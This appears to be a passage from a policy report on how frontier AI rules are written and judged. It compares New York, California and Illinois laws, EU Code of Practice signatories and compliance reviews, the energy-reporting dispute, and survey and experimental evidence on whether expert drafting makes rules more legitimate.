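New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, as California's SB 53 does. But it gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. California's legislature had dropped a similar duty from SB 53, so California had the expert report but not the strictest checks. This suggests that bargaining among politicians and companies mattered more than the report.

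A researcher would make the comparison systematic by coding each law's provisions with the same instructions and then tracking what happens once they apply. The main weakness is that the three laws are not independent. California's working group cited bills from New York and Illinois, New York's governor negotiated amendments that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53, and Illinois legislators could read the California group's report.

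The laws' effects will also be hard to separate, because a large developer has to obey all three and probably runs one safety programme for the whole country. If its models become safer in 2028, the cause could be the Illinois auditors, the New York deadline or a new head of safety. Reporting times are easier to compare, because the same incident may have to be reported to regulators in different states by different deadlines.

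### Who signed the EU Code and what reviewers found

To measure uptake, a researcher needs to know who could have signed as well as who did, and then check whether signatories keep their commitments. The European Commission listed 21 full signatories as of September 2026.

| Position on the Code | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 13 others |
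| Signed only Safety and Security | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk and rejected the other two, which counts against the view that the chairs' worries about catastrophe made the Code unacceptable. The total of 21 signatories is also weak evidence of support for that chapter, since many of the smaller ones probably do not make models with systemic risk.

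The most detailed compliance review covers the Act's duty to publish a summary of a model's training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded the five documents they found on 242 points.

| Model | Signed the Code? | Transparency | Usefulness |
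|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | No | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | Yes | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | No | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik (SpeakLeash) | No | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | Yes | D | F |

An organisation that had not signed produced the best summary. The worst came from Microsoft, a signatory, although it never labelled its document as the required summary. When asked whether it had used public data for training, Microsoft answered that it follows the laws on personal information.

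However, this is a poor test of expert drafting, because the duty comes from the Act and the AI Office wrote the template for the summary. A missing summary is not always a breach, either. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, although several of the large companies had released newer ones. The graders' perfect agreement also cannot be treated like agreement between two independent readers, because one person scored each document and a colleague then checked the scores with that person.

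The SaferAI scores show no simple link between signing the Code and stronger safety commitments. Meta, which has not signed, scored 21%, above Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere, all of which have signed or belong to a company that has. But SaferAI did not set out to test compliance with the Code. For example, it scored Anthropic's older safety policy and left out the compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025.

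*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes how OpenAI relates its safety, security and transparency work to the Code. A company's own account of its work can help an inspector find the right documents, but it cannot replace the inspection.

Better evidence may come from the regulator. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office now takes complaints from the public, from companies that build on the models and from whistleblowers.

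The Office's unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so the Office will probably have to rely heavily on what companies tell it. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the Act's reliance on self-regulation leaves providers wide discretion, which could weaken the limits on AI agents. A company may therefore comply fully with the Code without being very safe.

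### The energy-reporting inquiry

The dispute over energy data is a test of whether the Code follows the Act. Annex XI of the Act requires companies to document a model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. If they do not know it, they may estimate it from the computing resources they used. Oliver and Bommasani's Transparency chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* provides a form for the information the Act requires, but lets companies omit the energy figure in some cases where they lack the data.

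Sergey Lagodinsky, the MEP who later complained to the Ombudsman, called this a loophole before the Commission approved the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*, reports that Lagodinsky urged the Commission to fix the loophole when it assessed whether the Code was adequate. The Commission told him that it could only judge the Code as a whole, not amend it.

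The Ombudsman opened her inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* says she asked the Commission to address the energy exemption and explain why it could not assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how it would decide whether to adopt the Code through an implementing act, which would give the Code general validity in the EU.

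The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data. This does not settle whether the Code conflicts with the Act, because only a court can give a binding ruling. Lagodinsky has the better argument on the text, since the Act already provides a way for companies that do not know the energy figure to estimate it. The chairs could reply that a company renting computers may lack even the information for an estimate.

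The Commission's later work gives that reply some support. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a study, then still under way, on how to measure energy use from training through to everyday operation. The drafters may have given up some fidelity for feasibility, and a review that scored only fidelity or only feasibility would not have shown such a trade-off.

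The Commission's position matters beyond energy. If it can only accept or reject a code as a whole, a small conflict with the statute is likely to survive, because rejecting the code over one line in a form would be drastic. Drafters would therefore need a thorough legal check before submitting the text.

### Why signatures can reward weak rules

A company decides whether to sign by comparing the cost of following the Code with the cost of proving compliance another way. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. If the drafters remove a costly duty, signing becomes more attractive even though the Code now requires less. Every company could sign a code that only described what they all did already, without changing anything they do.

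Suppose 20 equally risky companies can choose whether to sign. A strict code would cut the risk at each signatory by 30%, but only ten sign, so the average cut is 15%. A weak code would cut the risk by 5%, and all 20 sign. Counted by signatures, the weak code looks twice as successful, but it achieves a third as much. (The example assumes that companies that do not sign change nothing, which is too pessimistic here because the Act still binds them.)

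Whether companies sign also depends on how much they fear the consequences of not signing. Many can decide to sign even a strict code if the regulator examines non-signatories more closely, while a sensible code can attract few signatures if nobody expects enforcement. Most signatories joined the Code before the Commission could fine anyone, so their decisions may have reflected reputation and expectations as much as the text.

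Meta's refusal is equally ambiguous. The Code's requirements may have been too demanding, or Meta may have expected to get better terms by holding out. Researchers would learn more by recording what each company did before signing and what it changed afterwards. They would then credit the Code only with changes that similar companies that had not signed did not also make.

### The missing counterfactual

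Whether experts produced a better rule depends on what another group would have written for the same statute, under the same deadline and pressure, but that other rule was never written. If the Code turns out well, a panel of officials might still have done as well or better, and if it fails, the task may have been impossible for anyone.

Comparing the Code's drafts with each other does not test expert drafting, because the same 13 people led the work on all of them. The companies' own safety frameworks are a better comparison, since they show what industry writes for itself. Most of them are weak by SaferAI's criteria, but SaferAI notes that those criteria resemble parts of the Code, so using them would favor the Code. The frameworks and the Code are also not independent, because the chairs borrowed from the frameworks and companies have since revised theirs with the Code in mind.

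### Parallel drafting and blind review

An appointing body could create the missing comparison between researcher-led and official-led drafting by having several groups write the same provision. For incident reporting, for instance, it might set up four groups led by independent researchers and four led by officials, and give each the same statute, evidence, legal support and deadline. It would draw the ordinary members at random from one pool of qualified applicants, so that the groups differed mainly in who led them.

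The test needs several groups of each kind because, with only one of each, a brilliant or quarrelsome chair could decide the result. With four of each, there are 70 possible sets of four texts that could take the top four places. If leadership made no difference, the researchers' texts would take all four by luck 1 time in 70, or 1.4% of the time. With two groups of each kind, they would take the top two places by luck 1 time in 6.

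An editor would then put the texts into the same format and remove the names. Lawyers would check them against the statute, compliance officers would apply them to test cases, and engineers would estimate the costs. Another team could look for loopholes by trying to obey each text on paper without reducing the danger. Reviewers should also guess who wrote each text. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed, and their opinion of the writers may have influenced the scores.

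Companies have little reason to lobby parallel groups whose texts will never apply to them, so a practice exercise might favour drafters who write well but would give in easily in a real negotiation. The appointing body could give companies a reason to lobby by promising to adopt one of the two highest-scoring texts. It would also have to publish the scoring method in advance, or it could choose the text it wanted and find reasons afterwards.

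Blind review alone would cost much less, because rival texts already exist. Reviewers could compare the Code's reporting provisions with those of California and New York, or the chairs' wording on outside assessment with the wording that companies proposed. The comparison could show which text is clearer and harder to evade, but not what caused the differences, since the drafters had different powers and deadlines. The AI Office could use the results when it next revises the Code.

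## How to test whether expert drafting makes rules more legitimate

People may deny that an expert group had any right to write a rule, even if blind reviewers agree that the group wrote the better one. Auditors can judge largely from documents whether the process met a standard of fairness and accountability, but finding out whether people accept the process and the rule takes surveys and experiments. The answers can differ, as in a Belgian experiment where fairer consultation made people think better of the procedure but no more willing to accept the rule. Experiments in other fields suggest that people prefer experts to advise and elected politicians to decide, but care most about what the decision is.

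### What a process audit checks

A process audit checks what a group did against a standard set in advance. The auditor asks who could speak, how long they had, whether the drafters answered comments, whether the group published its members' interests and disagreements, and who could overrule the group.

Expert drafting is easiest to test when the appointing body has written rules for itself. In 2025 the European Ombudsman found maladministration because the Commission had bypassed its own Better Regulation rules, which are meant to keep EU lawmaking evidence-based, transparent and inclusive. *EU Commission bypassed transparency rules for sustainability legislation* (Ndure, 2025) reports that the cases concerned urgent proposals, including one on companies' sustainability duties. The EU Code is harder to audit because Article 56 of the AI Act contains very little procedure. An auditor has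 to choose a standard from elsewhere, and that choice can determine the verdict.

The checklist below gives credit only for what documents show. "Not shown" means that the published record does not contain enough evidence to answer the question, not that the answer is "no".

| Question | EU Code | California's group | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could outsiders comment on a full draft? | Yes, if the AI Office had approved them | Yes, anyone | Not shown |
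| How long did they have? | Two weeks for the first draft, nearly four for the second | Three weeks | Not shown |
| Did the drafters answer comments? | Partly, in general notes on what had changed | Partly, in an anonymous summary | Not shown |
| Did the public learn members' interests? | Partly, their main posts | Partly, their affiliations | Partly, their biographies |
| Did the public learn where members disagreed? | Not shown | Not shown | No, only that members need not endorse every point |
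| Could a public authority overrule the group? | Partly, by rejecting the whole text | Yes, the legislature could ignore any of it | No, but the findings bind nobody |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because a short comment period matters much less if a legislature can still change everything. California's group does best on the last question, but the table omits that Newsom chose it without an open call or published criteria. An answer of "partly" can also hide the interest people most wanted to know about. Fei-Fei Li's listed affiliation, for example, was Stanford, with no mention of her AI start-up.

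A formal right to comment also gives participants less say than it appears to. Participants in the EU Code had only two weeks to comment in writing on the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and roughly one in thirty could speak at a working-group meeting. Civil society groups were often limited to reacting with emojis on an online platform, according to the campaigners' investigation that CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* summarises. The European Writers' Council complains in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) that creators and civil society were "systematically pushed aside". An auditor could check such complaints by counting meetings and speaking time by type of participant, but would need the minutes and attendance lists, which the AI Office has not published.

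### What surveys show about who should govern AI

In opinion surveys, people say whom they trust, and their answers depend heavily on the task. Gallup found that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to do it. Respondents could evidently choose more than one option. When it came to writing the rules, 54% wanted the government to do it and 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set.

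The closest survey evidence on experts as decision-makers is the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025). American adults ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations as the top three bodies to determine how advanced AI develops, with the companies building it fourth. But the institute campaigns for stricter rules, and determining how a technology develops is a much bigger job than drafting a code.

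Many people have no firm view. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the spring of 2025. Of these, 78% rated the importance of having someone oversee the most capable AI systems at least 6 out of 10. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Partnerships between countries, or between government and business, were the most popular of the named options. The survey did not offer a body of experts as an option.

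### What choice experiments add

In a choice experiment, each respondent picks between two invented proposals whose features a computer has assigned at random. If proposals attributed to governments win more often than those attributed to companies, the difference must come from the stated author, apart from chance. Respondents also have to weigh one feature against another, whereas in an ordinary survey they can say yes to everything.

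Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals covered AI at work, in policing and in war. They varied in purpose (safety or innovation), author (government authorities or technology firms) and level (national or international). People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, but chose government-written proposals only about 3 points more often than those written by firms.

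The 3-point gap understates the preference somewhat, because both proposals had the same kind of author in about 43% of the pairs, and those pairs can't be used to measure it. In the other 57%, the gap is roughly 3 / 0.57, or 5 points, so the government's proposal won by about 53% to 47%. The same correction gives about 60% to 40% for safety over innovation.

The preference for government also varied by country and subject. Brazilians slightly preferred companies as authors, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Respondents as a whole had no clear preference when the subject was AI at work.

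Lundgren and Tallberg did not include independent experts among the options for who writes the rules. Two other experiments focus more on who oversees AI than on who writes the rules. Rozas and Pérez-Durán, in *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, had 1,200 people in Spain compare versions of an EU agency with different boards, ethics committees and powers. Leidorf-Tidå and König (2026), in *Designing for trust*, varied which stakeholders take part in regulating AI and surveyed people in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden.

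### Experts and consultation in other fields

The most useful evidence on experts comes from a survey experiment on Italian tax and drug policy. In August 2021, Vittori, Rojon and Pilet (2024, *Beyond parliamentarism*) asked 5,008 Italians to imagine a new inheritance tax and, separately, the legalisation of soft drugs. They randomly varied who had been consulted and who had made the decision. A little over 400 people saw each of the 12 versions and rated that way of making the decision from 1 to 7.

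Opponents of the tax, identified by an earlier question about property tax, rated Parliament higher if it had first consulted a group of experts. Supporters did too, but the difference could have been due to chance. A government of experts that decided alone was rated no higher than Parliament alone, and supporters of the tax rated it lower. Earlier experiments that Vittori and colleagues cite had similar results. In one from seven European countries, people chose a process 9 percentage points more often if independent experts rather than the national government designed the policy. Experts had no such advantage over parliament in making the final decision.

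Beyers and Arras (2020), in *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, tested how consultation affects acceptance of a rule-making procedure. They gave 2,138 citizens and 228 company leaders in Belgium a newspaper article about an invented European Environment Agency rule requiring organic packaging for all food. The five versions of the article differed only in whom the agency had consulted. The table shows acceptance of the procedure on a scale from 0 to 1.

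| Whom the agency consulted | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of citizen groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Anyone, through an open consultation | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| A committee of both business and citizen groups | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Citizens rated a committee of only business groups no better than consulting nobody. Citizens and company leaders both gave the mixed committee their highest score, although among company leaders its lead over the open consultation could have been due to chance. The citizens came from a self-selected panel, and only 4.4% of the companies approached took part, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact scores.

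None of this changed how far people accepted the packaging rule. People who accepted the procedure also tended to accept the rule, but this is more likely because those who already liked the rule judged the procedure more kindly than because accepting the procedure led them to accept the rule. Among citizens, acceptance of the rule was 0.51 higher for those who completely accepted the procedure than for those who completely rejected it. If accepting the procedure had caused that difference, the mixed committee's gain of 0.17 in acceptance of the procedure should have increased acceptance of the rule by about 0.09 (0.17 × 0.51). The measured effect was 0.00, give or take 0.04.

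Beyers and Arras are more hopeful. They found the link was stronger among right-wing citizens, who were more inclined to dislike the rule, and conclude that an acceptable procedure helps such people live with a decision. They may be right, but they randomised only the consultation, not people's opinion of it, so people's view of the rule could have shaped their opinion of the consultation instead.

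A German study of algorithms in policing and health care also found that people care more about results than process. Its more than 3,000 participants were willing to give up transparency and stakeholder involvement for small gains in effectiveness (*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*). A group could therefore do well on every item of the checklist and still convince few people, and a closed group might meet little resistance if its rule is popular.

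People are more willing to hand decisions to experts whose positions are close to their own, according to experiments in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom reported in *Parliament, people or technocrats?* (Beiser-McGrath and colleagues, 2021). If this holds for AI, a chair known for warning about catastrophe would make a panel more acceptable to people who share that worry and less acceptable to everyone else.

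Researchers could test this by asking people to choose between pairs of invented drafting groups. The descriptions would vary the authors (independent researchers, officials, companies or a citizen panel), the chair's public position on catastrophic risk, the body that gives final approval and the strictness of the rule. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two kinds of author, researchers would need people to judge about 4,400 descriptions of each kind, or 17,400 in all. If each person compared three pairs, that would take about 2,900 people, and probably more, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

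### The dispute over expert authority

The case for delegating to experts rests on results. If a code prevents an attack on a power grid, people are safer whoever wrote it. An elected legislature can set the aim and leave the means to specialists, as many countries do when they let central banks set interest rates. It can also take back that authority if the specialists fail.

Opponents reply that doing a job well does not give anyone the right to do it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its exercise is rightful. Social media companies let far more people publish than ever before, yet the public came to ask why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. Meta created an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews its content decisions. In Abiri's view, the board could justify how Meta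 moderates speech but not Meta's power to do so.

The objection is strongest when experts choose which risks matter. No test can show whether a company should spend its next million on preventing cyberattacks or discrimination, even though a test can show how much a model helps a hacker. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, makes a similar point about a blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published in June 2026. The blueprint confined "safety" to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-improving AI and loss of control, which left out privacy, discrimination and fraud. Khan calls this the document's "most consequential framing choice", defensible because the included risks could be catastrophic, but also convenient for OpenAI. Independent researchers lack OpenAI's commercial motive, but they make the same kind of choice when they draw up a list of mandatory risks.

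Defenders of the EU Code can answer that its drafting was democratic. An elected Parliament had passed the AI Act, hundreds of organisations commented on the drafts, and the Commission and the member states approved the result. *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), from the British think tank Chatham House, credits the drafters with "a playbook for democratically making decisions about AI" and praises the process as transparent and inclusive. It is fair to call the process inclusive in terms of who could join, but generous to call it transparent when the comments and minutes are unpublished. Chatham House also acknowledges complaints about privileged access, and about the speed and technical difficulty that kept some groups out. It wants the AI Office to report publicly on what the office learned, including which meetings should be open and how to handle lobbying by some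 of the world's most powerful companies.

Elected politicians had some influence on the Code. The MEP Brando Benifei said legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final text, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. But they did so through pressure rather than a vote, and companies could apply the same pressure. Abiri wants important AI rules to come from institutions whose authority people already recognise, with reasons that ordinary people can follow and a real chance to challenge the result. The Code partly meets the first condition, through the Act and the final approval, but does less well on the other two.

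Some critics also expect a political backlash. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *The democracy seesaw*, the economist Gabriele Gratton and the doctoral student Jacob Edenhofer argue that power moved to central banks, fiscal committees and international courts at the same time as populist parties broke through in almost all advanced democracies. The timing alone does not show that one caused the other, since distrust of ordinary politicians could have encouraged both.

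Most people would let experts decide how to test a model for hacking skills, but not how many deaths are acceptable. The Code's list of risks is a harder case because it falls between the two. The democratic side has the better argument about that list, but legislators have to be willing to decide what belongs on it. The AI Act's negotiators left it unclear whether systemic risk includes discrimination, leaving that political choice to the Code's chairs.

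### Which remedies the evidence supports

The evidence gives some support to open calls and more to deliberate balance. In Belgium, letting anyone comment raised citizens' acceptance of the procedure by 0.09, and a committee with both business and citizen groups raised it by 0.17. An appointing body could do both by recruiting openly and then making sure that rival interests have seats. It might also balance researchers' opinions on catastrophic risk, although the Belgian finding is about interest groups and may not apply to researchers' views.

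Published declarations of interests help auditors and journalists but may not make the public more willing to accept a group. In the earlier experiments that Beyers and Arras review, details of how officials had reached a decision made little difference to acceptance and sometimes reduced it. Explaining the reasons for a policy worked better. Drafters who have time for only one kind of openness should therefore probably publish their reasons for accepting or rejecting the main comments. Khan also recommends open consultation and stated reasons, but to keep regulated companies from gradually taking over a body that keeps revising its own rules.

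None of these experiments tests recusal, in which members with a conflict of interest stay out of the work it affects. The business-only committee's poor score suggests that citizens dislike one-sided industry influence, but not that they would object to a few company specialists in a mixed group. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested such a mixture before governments had agreed on the panel's terms. Their main expert committee would exclude people with current ties to industry or government, while each working group could include up to three specialists with industry ties. Recusal would be a useful addition, because a company's employee could then help explain how models work without judging an incident involving their employer.

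Minority reports would improve a group's audit, but nobody knows whether they would increase or reduce acceptance. The experts and politicians agreed in every version of the Italian experiment, and Vittori and colleagues warn that visible disagreement might change people's reactions significantly. Morse and colleagues proposed that the UN panel's experts include all credible positions. They also proposed letting any government on a supervising council add a footnote of dissent, and letting two-thirds of the council change the text. The footnotes are safer, because a two-thirds vote could also remove a correct but unwelcome finding.

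The evidence for citizen panels is weaker than their popularity among reformers suggests. In Italy, consulting citizens before Parliament decided did not make the process more acceptable, although letting them decide by referendum did. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, point out that earlier studies had not considered the damage that might follow if politicians reject a panel's advice. A panel would also need the right task. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that citizens can develop sound norms about safety and responsibility, but are poorly placed to diagnose a technical failure and might need dangerous information to do so. On this view, a citizen panel could advise on whether discrimination belongs on a list of mandatory risks and leave specialists to decide how to test for it.

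The Italian and seven-country experiments give the best support to legislative approval after expert advice. American opinion also favours letting a public authority make the final decision. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 49% of respondents would usually let the government decide when it disagrees with an AI company about safety, and 16% would let the company decide.

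Approval of the EU Code would mean more if Parliament and the member states could change individual provisions. They could vote separately on the list of risks and leave the technical methods, which need updating more often, to the drafters. But elected bodies can also weaken a text, as California's legislature did when it dropped the outside audits.
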